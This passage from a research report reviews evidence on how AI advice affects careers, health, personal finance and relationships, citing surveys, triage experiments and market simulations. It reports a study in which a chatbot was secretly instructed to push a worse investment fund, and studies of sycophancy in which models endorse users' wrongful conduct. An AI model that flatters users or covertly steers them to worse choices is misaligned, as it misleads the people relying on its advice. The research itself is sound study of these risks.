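So far, students' choices show no clear sign that AI advice is steering them all the same way. The Economic Innovation Group, in *How Students and Recent Grads are Responding to the Rise of AI*, does not see them avoiding degrees that are exposed to AI. A Goldman Sachs analysis, described in Fortune (2026), suggests that students may be changing their choice of major faster than in past shifts because AI is so much in the news. Even if they are, headlines, parents or friends could be the cause as easily as chatbots.

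### Fewer first jobs and fewer mentors

A first job also gives a young worker people to ask for advice. The Stanford Social Innovation Review notes that entry-level jobs have traditionally trained people as well as getting work done. In testimony to a US Senate committee, Heck argued that AI may reduce both the number of "gateway" jobs, such as bookkeeping and customer service, and how much people learn in them. He thinks the loss of learning gets less attention and may matter more.

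The loss of mentors could strengthen the social loop. A graduate who never gets a first job has no manager to tell her that a course is worthless or that a rival firm is hiring, so she asks a chatbot. Ten years later, the next graduate has fewer experienced people in the field to ask. No study here has measured this, and the 3% to 8% fall in the entry-level share of postings is too small to remove most mentors. The fall would matter more if it continued for a decade, or if juniors who were hired stopped asking colleagues their questions.

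AI may not fully replace what colleagues teach, though the evidence is slight. In a survey reported in *Gen Z is learning with AI more than anyone* (Sataua, 2026), the youngest workers used AI to learn more than other generations did, but 57% of them struggled to apply what they learned to their jobs. New workers have always found this hard, so it would help to compare the figure with that of similar workers who learned from a supervisor.

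### Whether AI helps people find work

The best evidence that AI helps people get hired is about help with writing, not advice about what to do. Cui and colleagues estimate that access to the letter-writing tool raised a worker's chance of hearing from an employer by 5.2%. The estimate was statistically significant at the 5% level but did not hold up in all their checks. The tool most improved the letters of workers whose earlier letters were less tailored. Cui and colleagues also cite Wiles, Munyikwa and colleagues, who found that older, non-generative writing assistance improved workers' job prospects without making employers less satisfied.

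These results and the argument that AI destroys a useful signal can both be right, though they seem to conflict. The older tools mainly improved the writing, which can help an employer see ability that clumsy English had hidden. A chatbot can also tailor the application automatically, which can make it look as though the applicant has thought about the job and hide how much they understood.

One applicant's gain may also be another's loss. Cui and colleagues found no change in total interviews, hires or wages on the site after the tool arrived. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation of a market where applications gave employers no information about ability, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5%, but the number of jobs filled fell by only 1.5%. The number of hires can therefore stay almost the same while different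 people get the work. The simulation probably overstates the harm, because real applications kept some of their value and the simulated employers could not find new ways to judge ability.

People with no contacts in an industry have the most to gain from an AI adviser, which can explain how to get in but can't vouch for them as a contact could. AI may also make it easier for these outsiders to apply but harder to stand out. After ChatGPT's release, people who had never won a job on Freelancer.com sent 21% of applications there, up from 13% before. But employers came to put less weight on cover letters and more on past work, and these newcomers had the least past work to show.

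In a fair test, researchers would offer an AI careers adviser to a random half of a group of jobseekers without professional contacts, then record how long each person in the group took to find a job, what it paid and whether they still had it a year later.

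## Health: AI advice where a clinician is hard to reach

As with careers, the people with the most to gain from AI health advice may be those who have nobody else to ask. Surveys in the United States and Britain show that some users are in this position, but that many more turn to AI because it is quick. Most of the shortages that lead people to AI predate chatbots, so they are not part of the social loop.

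### How many people ask, and why

The US health policy research organisation KFF (2026) polled 1,343 adults in February and March 2026. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 Americans in June for the Pew Research Center. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) reports a Gallup survey of 5,660 adults from late 2025. In Britain, where visits to a general practitioner (GP) are free through the National Health Service (NHS), King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026) reports a March survey of 2,093 adults.

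| Survey | Adults who use AI for health | Cost or access as a reason | What users did about professional care |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Health, US | 25% | 14% of recent users could not pay for a visit; 16% could not reach a provider | 14% of recent users skipped a visit in the past 30 days because of AI advice |
| KFF, US | 32% in the past year | Major reasons: 19% of users could not afford a provider; 18% had no regular provider or could not get an appointment | 58% of those who asked about physical health later followed up with a provider |
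| King's College London, UK | 15% instead of contacting the NHS; 25% in addition to it | 25% of users were waiting too long for NHS services | 21% of users had at some time decided against seeking professional advice because of AI |
| Kikuchi and colleagues, US | 34% | 22% of all adults use it because it is cheap or free | – |

Users cited speed more often than cost or lack of access to care. In KFF's poll, 65% of users said wanting quick information or support was a major reason, more than three times the share who cited cost. KFF's figures imply that about 6% of all American adults asked AI about their health in the past year with cost as a major reason. The share is about the same for lack of a provider or an appointment, and many people are probably in both groups.

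Poorer Americans are less likely than richer ones to ask AI about their health, but those who do are much more likely to ask because they cannot pay to see a doctor. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 48% of upper-income Americans use chatbots for health, compared with 28% of those on lower incomes. Richer people also use chatbots more in general. In the Gallup survey, which Raynes and Maese also describe in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, 32% of recent users with household incomes below $24,000 had turned to AI because they could not pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% of those with incomes of $180,000 or more.

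Insurance seems to affect whether people ask AI about their mental health more than whether they ask about their physical health. KFF found that uninsured Americans were about twice as likely as insured ones to have asked AI about their mental health (30% against 14%), but no more likely to have asked about their physical health. Uninsured people tend to be younger, and younger people use AI more, so lack of insurance may explain only part of the difference.

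In Britain, people wait for care more often than they go without it because of the price. *AI- CA Views* (Pennell, 2026) summarises public feedback collected by Healthwatch, a patients' organisation, in which people said they had turned to AI because of delays in seeing a GP or physiotherapist or getting through to the NHS phone line. In the King's College London survey, 39% of users said they had not been sure their concern was serious enough for a GP. These people were using AI to decide whether they needed a doctor, which is harder for a chatbot than explaining a lab result.

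*Why Patients Turn to AI Chatbots for Health Advice* (GMJ News, 2026) describes a medical journal commentary which argues that growing reliance on chatbots reflects poor access to care, not just a liking for technology. The surveys support this for a substantial minority of users. Some Claude users also said they had no professional to turn to, though Anthropic does not say how many. People asked about medication doses and infant care, among other things, and Claude typically recommended that they seek human guidance. This advice is generally sensible but of little use to people who have already said they cannot get that guidance.

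### Skipped visits

Raynes and Maese estimate that 14 million Americans skipped a visit within 30 days because of AI advice. This is hard to reconcile with West Health's figure of 66 million users, since 14% of 66 million is about 9 million. According to West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*, 2,407 people answered the question. They make up 43% of the sample, so the estimate may cover more people than the 25% who count as users.

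West Health also reports that 84% of recent users still saw a provider. This appears to be the share who answered no when asked whether AI advice had stopped them from seeing a provider they would otherwise have seen. People who never meant to see a provider would also have answered no, so the 84% probably overstates how many got professional care.

Skipping a visit can be reasonable. A person with a cold who stays home avoids a trip and leaves an appointment free for someone else. Among recent users in the Gallup survey, 19% said AI had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures, but they may not have been able to tell which ones were unnecessary. None of the surveys compared skipped visits with medical records, which would show how many people later needed treatment for the same problem.

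AI also encourages people to consult professionals. In the King's College London survey, 76% of users said a chatbot had at some point encouraged them to seek professional advice. In the Gallup survey, 46% of users said AI had made them more confident in talking to a provider. Few people seem to treat AI as an authority, since only 4% of recent users strongly trusted its accuracy and about a third distrusted it. Evidently some people act on advice they doubt, perhaps because they have nothing better.

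### Shortages that AI did not cause

Medical care was expensive in the United States and slow to reach in Britain long before ChatGPT. A woman who asks a chatbot about her knee because the physiotherapist has a four-month waiting list is relying on AI because of a shortage that AI did not cause. Her case shows that people turn to AI when other help is missing, presumably whatever the cause of the shortage, but not that AI is creating the need for its own advice.

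AI could make care harder to get by putting people out of work. Many Americans get health insurance from their employer, so those who lose their jobs to automation may lose their coverage too. If being uninsured really does double the use of AI for mental health, as KFF's raw comparison suggests, these job losses could lead more people to rely on AI advice. But the surveys did not record why people were uninsured, and the evidence that AI has caused job losses is mixed.

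### An experiment with imaginary symptoms

How well AI can stand in for a missing clinician depends on the advice people manage to get from it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,298 people in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). They agreed on the best response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

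Each participant worked through up to two scenarios. The researchers randomly assigned participants either to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, as a control group, to use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, often the NHS's. Participants then chose how to respond to each scenario and named the medical conditions they thought relevant.

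| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition named | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| By the model, while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| By the participant, in the final answer | 34.5% or less | 34.5% or less | 34.5% or less |

The control group did better than people using AI at naming a relevant condition, doing so in 47% of cases, according to The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck*. People using AI chose the right next step in no more than 44.2% of cases, not significantly different from the control group. Even when given the whole scenario, the models chose the right response only 56.3% of the time on average.

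Part of the problem was what participants told the models. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with a message that left out important information. Participants mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of these. Several participants mainly asked narrow questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress, which limited how useful the model's answers could be.

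Participants also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models' replies included an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

The models made errors of their own. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Someone with no medical training is unlikely to notice that such an answer is wrong.

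Participants often had a correct suggestion on the screen and did not use it, so this was mostly not a failure of overreliance. One participant showed good judgement by holding back some details to test the model's suggestions against them.

The scoring may exaggerate the gap between the models and the participants. An answer counted as correct if it included one correct condition, and wrong guesses were not penalised, so listing many possibilities was an advantage. The participants were also paid £2.25 to imagine being ill. Real patients can describe sensations that no scenario mentions and have more reason to keep asking questions, although fear and pain could make both harder.

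### Newer models

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and models have improved greatly since. But most newer tests leave out the patient, who must explain the problem and act on the answer. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this the "preformulation gap", because the tests start from a case that someone has already described clearly.

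One such test examined ChatGPT Health, a consumer product that OpenAI launched in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* used 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions. In 52% of emergencies, the product recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. It also recommended too much care in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home, according to *CARE-Bench* (2026). In borderline cases, its recommendations often changed, usually towards less urgent care, when the patient's family or friends played down the symptoms. This is a particular danger for people who have only family and friends to consult.

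The 52% needs some caution because, according to *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), it comes from only four of the 60 cases. In the paper's own tests, six leading models given the original prompts recommended an acceptable level of care 81.8% of the time. When the cases were rewritten as free text, accuracy was 84.7% if they included objective findings but 72.6% if they contained only symptoms. The lower figure is more relevant here because people who cannot reach a clinician will usually have only symptoms to report.

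A chatbot could get some of the missing information by asking the right questions, as a doctor does. *SymptomAI* (2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five versions of an AI symptom checker, to test whether prompting the AI to ask follow-up questions made its diagnoses more accurate. Unlike the Oxford-led experiment, the trial dealt with real symptoms, but it measured the quality of the AI's diagnoses, not whether people then made better decisions.

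*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) comes closer to measuring what people gain. It offered 5,960 American users of the Google Health App either an ordinary chatbot or one of two AI agents that guided them through preparing for a medical visit. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations more comprehensive than the chatbot's and similarly safe. Agent users were more likely than chatbot users to feel prepared and confident about what to ask. AI can evidently be designed to make people more active patients, but this kind of help is for people who have a clinician to visit.

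### Better than doctors on difficult cases

In October 2026, Microsoft published results in *Science* in which its AI system, MAI-DxO, diagnosed cases more accurately than physicians did. The system, announced in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), has several AI agents act as a panel of doctors who question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reports that it was right in 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. General physicians were right in 36% when they could use textbooks and the internet, and in 22% when they could not. On cases from American emergency departments, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

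Hospitals normally give cases as difficult as the first set to specialists or teams, but the comparison included neither, as Сизов (2026) notes in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*. Сизов adds that much of the gain came from the underlying models, and that Microsoft's panel method improved results further. If so, ordinary chatbots that use the same models should share some of the improvement.

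These results matter most to people without a doctor, but they leave out what those people find hardest. MAI-DxO could order a test and get the result, whereas someone at home cannot order a scan. The patient was also simulated, and Bean and colleagues had found that simulated patients were a poor guide to real ones. When GPT-4o played the patient in their experiment, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people did. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at a Boston hospital, which should show how much of the advantage remains.

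### Why rare errors are harder to catch

A more accurate AI is more reasonable to rely on, but its remaining errors are harder to catch. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, and a user doubts half the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones. She doubts 180 answers, of which 100 are wrong, so her doubts are worth following up. If a better AI gives only 10 wrong answers in 1,000 and she doubts them at the same rates, she doubts 104 answers, of which only 5 are wrong. Once she finds that her doubts are nearly always mistaken, she may reasonably stop acting on them.

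Even if she then misses every error, she misses 10 instead of 100. She is worse off only if the remaining errors are, on average, more than ten times as harmful. That is possible in medicine, where a single missed emergency can do more harm than many bad answers about rashes. In the Gallup survey, 11% believed AI had recommended something unsafe, but that figure doesn't measure how common such errors are, because users may not notice the worst ones.

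People may be especially likely to miss an error that matches their own guess. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), an experiment on self-diagnosis, participants revised their answers and lost confidence much more when an AI contradicted them than when it agreed. Agreement gives people no reason to think again, so a man who thinks his chest pain is indigestion will probably not question a chatbot that says the same. The experiment did not test whether the advice was medically correct, so it cannot show how often people catch errors.

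A clinician could catch some of these errors if she has not lost her skill through using AI. People who turn to AI because they have no clinician lack this protection, but they also have the most to gain from a better adviser.

### Whether human services shrink

For someone with no clinician, AI advice should be compared with what they would otherwise do, such as search online or do nothing. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, the models of 2024 were no better than a search engine. Today's models are much more accurate, and a chatbot can help at three in the morning, when few other advisers are available. People without a clinician could benefit a lot if models also get better at asking about symptoms and giving one clear recommendation.

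Health services could use AI as a reason to provide less human care. A service that receives fewer calls might close a telephone line, or a clinic might leave a nurse's post empty because patients can ask a chatbot. People would then turn to AI because of a shortage that AI helped cause, as the social loop predicts. Those who do not use AI could lose the most. Kikuchi and colleagues found that only 17% of Americans aged 65 and over use chatbots for health, compared with 44% of those under 30, though older people generally need more care.

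TechTarget reports no signs that healthcare organisations plan to replace clinical staff with chatbots, and cites a Gallup finding that 73% of patients would most like to consult their doctor for health information. Even without such plans, services could shrink gradually through unfilled posts. The surveys asked patients about their habits and the experiments tested advice, so neither can show whether AI has changed the number of clinicians or appointments. Any effect may also take time to appear, because use is still growing. Bean and colleagues cite surveys in which one in six American adults asked chatbots about health at least monthly, and a later KFF poll puts the figure at 29%.

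AI could also make clinicians harder to reach by increasing demand. If chatbots told many people with minor complaints to see a doctor, as ChatGPT Health did in the triage test, waiting times would rise and more people would ask a chatbot while they waited. Bean and colleagues found no significant sign that AI made participants rate their cases as more serious, but they recommend watching for this effect as use grows. If people skipped visits instead, appointments would free up. A clinic could use these to shorten its waiting list or to justify cutting a post, but only cutting the post would leave patients more dependent on AI.

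## Money: AI advice that many people receive at once

Financial advice can affect people who never asked for it, whereas a wrong answer about a rash mostly harms the person who asked. When enough people buy or sell the same thing at once, its price moves, so advice that suits each person could disturb a market if millions followed it together. Reliance on AI would then cause further disruption, which is a necessary part of the social loop.

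### Who asks AI about money

Three-quarters of Americans sought financial guidance in the past year, and 18% of those, or roughly one adult in seven, asked an AI (Kemp, *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*). Gallup surveyed 5,075 adults from a probability-based panel in March and April 2026 (The Commercial Record, *Adults Using AI for Financial Help but Few Trust It*, 2026). Far more of the people who sought guidance (73%) did their own internet research, and some of them probably read AI-written summaries without counting this as asking an AI. Only 3% of adults had a great deal of confidence in AI's financial expertise.

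Money troubles seem to make people only slightly more likely to ask AI for advice. Among Americans who sought guidance, 21% of the financially stressed asked an AI, compared with 15% of those Gallup classed as financially fulfilled. The stressed group was much more likely to ask family (43% against 19%) and much less likely to use a professional adviser (14% against 60%).

Other surveys find more use, but among people who are more likely to use AI. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of members of Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in online research. Of the respondents, 48% had used AI for financial advice or information in the past three months, most often about saving and investing.

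Figures on losses are weaker. PBS News' *When managing your money* (2026) cites a survey in which 19% of 2,000 Americans said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice. The survey came from Pearl.com, a professional services platform that may benefit if people distrust chatbots. The figure is also hard to interpret without a comparison, since people lose money on advice from friends and professionals too, and a sound investment can fall in value.

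### A lifetime of following AI advice

Choukhmane and colleagues tested what would happen to people who followed AI advice throughout their lives. They asked 1,000 Americans to write three messages to an AI: one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend and one asking how to invest. The messages were short, and only 34% of the descriptions included a dollar amount.

The researchers then simulated 1,000 people from the age of 22, starting with no savings. Each year, they gave each simulated person messages written by a real respondent of similar age, income and employment status, and changed the figures in the messages to match the simulated person's. GPT-5.2 answered the messages, and a second model converted the answer into amounts to spend, save and invest. The simulation then drew that year's pay, job changes and investment returns at random, and the process repeated for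 the next year.

In one example, a 26-year-old earning $68,810 wanted to enjoy life more without sacrificing savings. GPT-5.2 suggested keeping an emergency fund, investing perhaps 15–25% of pay and spending what was left without guilt. The second model turned this advice into $44,378 of spending and $17,845 of saving for the year.

Users asked mostly about budgeting, types of investment and risk, but the AI often raised topics they had not mentioned. It brought up liquidity (how quickly people can get at their money) in 84% of answers, though only 6% of users had mentioned it. *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (Blumberg, 2026) gives 83%. The AI mentioned high-yield savings accounts in 59% of answers, compared with 3.5% of users' messages. A good adviser raises what a client has overlooked, but adding the same topics to so many answers makes the advice more uniform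 than the questions.

| | Respondents' actual finances | Simulated people who followed the AI every year |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $10,000 in savings | About 40% overall, and over 20% in every age group | Almost nobody by age 30 |
| Own any stocks | About two-thirds | Nearly everyone |
| Average share of savings in stocks | About 30% | About 65% |

The simulated people typically retired with more than $1 million. This overstates what advice would achieve, because they followed it perfectly for decades and the simulation left out housing and debt. When Choukhmane and colleagues applied a single round of advice to respondents' current finances, stock ownership rose by only 5 to 10 percentage points. They stress that they measured the effect of following the advice, and that just receiving it may have a much smaller effect.

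The advice was poor for people who lost their jobs. Their income fell by about half, and the AI recommended cutting their spending by a similar percentage, even when they had enough savings to cut less. In the economists' benchmark, spending barely fell. If AI put many people out of work at once and they all cut back this sharply, local businesses could lose customers and lay off staff. But unemployed people also cut their spending without AI advice, so the advice may not make such a slump worse.

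### When the chatbot promotes the worse product

GPT-5.2 had no instructions to sell anything in that simulation. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) at the University of Bayreuth tested what happens when a chatbot does have such instructions. The Evidence Investor figures mentioned earlier come from this experiment.

Participants first decided how much of 100 units of play money to invest in each of six periods. They then chose between two funds that tracked the same index. Fund A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, while Fund B charged 6 units and 3%. For someone investing 50 units, A leaves (50 − 2) × 0.91 = 43.7 before any growth, and B leaves (50 − 6) × 0.97 = 42.7. Growth is the same in both funds, so A is better for this person however the market performs, while B is better for anyone who invests 67 units or more.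 Participants received real money based on the result.

The researchers randomly instructed a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini to promote one of the funds, without telling participants. They presented the chatbot to some participants as their bank's and disclosed that the bank could benefit from the participants' choice, but not which fund it preferred. Others got advice from another participant, who earned a commission if the person they advised chose a particular fund.

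| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with no stated owner | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Another participant on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |

Without advice, 63.7% chose the better fund. Disclosing the bank's interest did not significantly change the chatbot's influence. People who said they worked as financial advisers were better at steering choices than the untrained advisers, but worse than the chatbot.

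Most savers could get a second opinion more easily than these participants, and would have more reason to, since participants earned only £4.46 on average. The difference between the funds was also small and hard to see. Even so, the chatbot influenced participants even when it was wrong. GPT-5 mini identified the better fund 99% of the time when the researchers asked it directly, so the harm came from their instruction. A company could send a similar instruction to every customer's chatbot on the same day, whereas a bank using human advisers to mislead people would have to persuade or pay each one.

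### Why shared errors do not cancel

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that this can make decisions worse overall, even when the algorithm is more accurate than the people using it.

Kleinberg and Raghavan modelled two firms that each hire one person from the same pool, choosing in a random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. If both use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second must take the next name on a list that may be wrong, whereas its own ranking would give it a fresh look at the remaining candidates. They proved that, under fairly mild conditions, the algorithm can be accurate enough that each firm does better by using it, whatever the other does, yet both would hire better people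 on average if neither used it. This can happen without any unexpected shock.

Unlike these firms, investors can all choose the same thing, but an error they share can add up. Suppose 10,000 savers have $100,000 each, and all of them should hold 60% of their savings in stocks. If they decide alone, each typically misses by 10 percentage points, some too high and some too low. These errors largely cancel, so the group's average typically misses by only 0.1 points (10 ÷ √10,000), or $1 million of their combined $1 billion. If they all follow an AI that recommends 65%, each misses by 5 points, half the typical error when deciding alone, but together they hold $50 million too much in stocks.

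Errors do not have to be identical to cause this problem. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give the general formula:

variance of the average error = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Here σ is the typical size of one person's error, N is the number of people and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The first term shrinks as more people join, but the second does not. In the example, a correlation of just 0.01 would make the group's typical error about 1 point, ten times what it would be if the errors were independent.

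The loss from monoculture has a limit, at least in hiring. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) extended the hiring model to any number of firms and sources of advice. They proved that, under broad conditions, firms that each act in their own interest get, in total, at least half the value they could get with the best possible choice of advisers. They find this reassuring, though a loss of nearly half would still be severe. The model leaves out changing prices, so the limit does not apply to a market crash.

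### How shared advice affects simulated markets

Different AI models seem to share some errors. Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each decision that responded to a gap between an asset's price and its true value. The rest was correlated between models, and more strongly between more capable ones. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference to the correlation. Averaging over even a very large number of such models would remove only about half the variance in this remaining part.

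In a simulated market, agreement between AI traders steadied the market when their information was good, and prices followed true value more closely as they replaced traders who bought and sold at random. But when the researchers gave every AI trader the same false commentary, saying that the asset was worth 25–30% less than it appeared, the AI traders made prices less accurate. With only AI traders in the market, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. The commentary also told the AI traders to trade on the false value, so this was a harsh test.

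Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulated AI agents that manage clients' investments and trade for them. One provider accounted for about 80% of chatbot use in September 2026. Kohli calculates that, at that concentration, the agents' opinions behave like those of only about two independent investors, however many clients they serve. These shared opinions mostly moved money from one stock to another, so they did not cause market-wide falls. The falls came from automatic rules that made many agents sell when prices dropped or became more volatile. In a replay of the 2020 crash, agents managing 10% of the market deepened the fall by about 8.6 percentage points.

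Kohli is an independent researcher, and these figures depend on the simulation's assumptions. But the distinction between shared opinions and automatic selling is useful. A person who asks a chatbot about a falling market still has to decide to sell and place the order, which gives her time to change her mind. Kohli's agents check risk every day and trade without waiting for the client. The danger of a crash may therefore depend more on how many people let AI trade for them than on how many ask it for advice.

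Advice on individual stocks could lead many people to buy shares in the same famous companies. Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026), in *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, found that several models recommended undiversified portfolios and chose stocks mainly by how much media attention the companies received. The general investment advice that Choukhmane and colleagues studied, by contrast, pointed mostly to diversified funds.

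### What regulators have seen

Herding happens when many investors make the same trades together. Financial authorities mostly worry about it among firms rather than households. In a 2024 report quoted by Investment Executive, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, warned that common AI models and data "could lead to increased correlations in trading, lending and pricing". A later FSB report examined how authorities could monitor AI use and its risks. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) warned that a weakness in widely used models could make many firms misjudge the same risks.

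Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank of England said in April 2026 it was testing how AI agents might herd in financial markets. Insurance Journal also reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee said that month that firms had not yet deployed advanced AI in ways that put the financial system at risk. In January, a parliamentary committee had raised concerns about unregulated financial advice from chatbots, but as a risk to consumers. Some of its witnesses warned about herding, but by AI trading systems.

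Experiments have found mixed evidence on whether AI herds. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) reviews Federal Reserve experiments in which AI agents herded less than people and relied mostly on their own information. In other research, models copied analysts' ratings when the prompt included them. None of the studies the paper reviews measured herding by AI agents in live markets.

There is also no good evidence yet that AI advice has made households herd, or trade alike. Researchers could check brokerage records from periods when a popular chatbot changed models or stopped working for a few hours. If AI advice causes herding, the chatbot's users should shift their trades together after a model change and trade less alike during an outage, while other investors' trades should change less.

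### What keeps people from moving together

People who ignore AI advice weaken its effect on markets. If only 1,000 of the 10,000 savers in the example followed the AI and the rest decided alone, the shared error would add about 0.5 points to the group's average instead of 5. Use in the United States is not far above that 10% level. Among baby boomers who sought guidance, only 7% asked an AI. Baby boomers tend to have more savings than younger people, so the share of household money that follows AI advice is probably smaller than the share of people who ask for it. For now, herding by households probably adds little to the loop gain.

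Personalisation also helps. Kohli assumes that 40% of the variation in agents' opinions comes from each client's circumstances. By his formula, doubling this to 80% would make the agents behave like about six independent investors instead of two. Competition between providers helps less. Even if no provider had a large share of the market, the agents would behave like only 3.5 independent investors by the same formula, because different models still tend to agree. Choukhmane and colleagues likewise got similar advice from GPT-5.2, a newer OpenAI model and Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

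The advice also varies somewhat by chance. When Choukhmane and colleagues sent GPT-5.2 the same messages five times, the recommended share of savings in stocks typically varied by 6.5 percentage points (one standard deviation). These differences largely cancel out across many people, but any bias the answers share remains.

People usually ask AI about different things, and Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno expect this variety to weaken a "monoculture of advice". In a crisis, though, many people may ask the same question on the same day. When messages in the simulation mentioned worries such as inflation or recession, GPT-5.2 recommended saving about 4 percentage points more of income and holding about 2 percentage points less of savings in stocks. This caution is reasonable for one household, but if all 10,000 savers followed the advice at once, they would move about $20 million out of stocks while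 prices were already falling.

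## Relationships: AI advice that agrees with the person asking

Advice about other people could make someone more dependent on AI even if her judgement didn't get worse. In June, Denise asked her chatbot how to answer her husband, who thought her retraining plan was a mistake. Suppose it replied that he was being unsupportive, and this made her surer that she was right, so they quarrelled and she stopped discussing money with him. She would then have one fewer person to ask about her next decision, so she would ask the chatbot.

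There is good experimental evidence that AI models readily take the user's side, that this changes what people intend to do about a conflict, and that people like it. It is an inference that this also damages relationships and so leaves people with fewer others to ask for advice.

### How readily AI models take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) measured how often 11 language models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. An AI model classified each answer as explicitly endorsing the action, explicitly declining to endorse it, or neither. The researchers excluded answers in the third group and calculated the share of the rest that endorsed the action.

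| What the models responded to | Number | Endorsed by people | Endorsed by the models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended requests for personal advice | 3,027 | 39% | About 87% |
| Reddit posts about conflicts in which other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements describing harmful, deceptive or illegal acts | 6,560 | – | 47% |

The 87% figure is based on reading "48% more than humans" in the paper as 48 percentage points more, as the paper's chart suggests. The paper's headline figure of 49% also seems to be in percentage points.

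The Decoder describes one of the Reddit cases, in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree because the park had no bins. In the most popular human reply, the commenter explained that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had not provided bins.

The 51% alone is weak evidence of flattery, because it could also reflect poor judgement. The researchers chose only posts whose writers Reddit had judged to be in the wrong, so an adviser that tossed a coin would have sided with the writer about 50% of the time. The general requests for advice are better evidence of flattery, because there the models endorsed the person asking far more often than people did.

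However, the human answers came from strangers, who had little reason to spare anyone's feelings. A close friend who heard only Denise's account might also take her side. The comparison therefore probably overstates how much more agreement people get from a chatbot than from the friends they would otherwise ask.

### What agreement does to a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes, in the role of someone whom Reddit users had blamed but GPT-4o had not. They read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it in an eight-round live chat with a model that took one of these two positions. Afterwards, everyone rated on seven-point scales how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to make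 amends, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect of agreement on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 points | −1.45 points |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 points | −1.03 points |
| Real conflict, discussed in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 points | −0.49 points |

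The effects were smallest for real conflicts, perhaps because people already had firm views about them. But half a point is still a noticeable change after one conversation. Participants were also less likely to apologise or admit fault in letters to the other person in the dispute after an agreeable response (50%) than after a disapproving one (75%).

A warmer tone made no significant difference to these effects. Participants trusted a reply more when they thought a person had written it, but labelling the same reply as AI did not significantly change how much it influenced them. Telling users they are talking to a machine is therefore unlikely to protect them.

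The experiments compared an agreeable model with a disapproving one, so we cannot tell how much of the difference each caused. The agreeable model may have made people stubborn, or the disapproving one may have made them contrite. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate test with 1,099 people that compared an agreeable AI with a neutral one. After a single conversation about a conflict, people who had used the agreeable AI did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who had used the neutral one.

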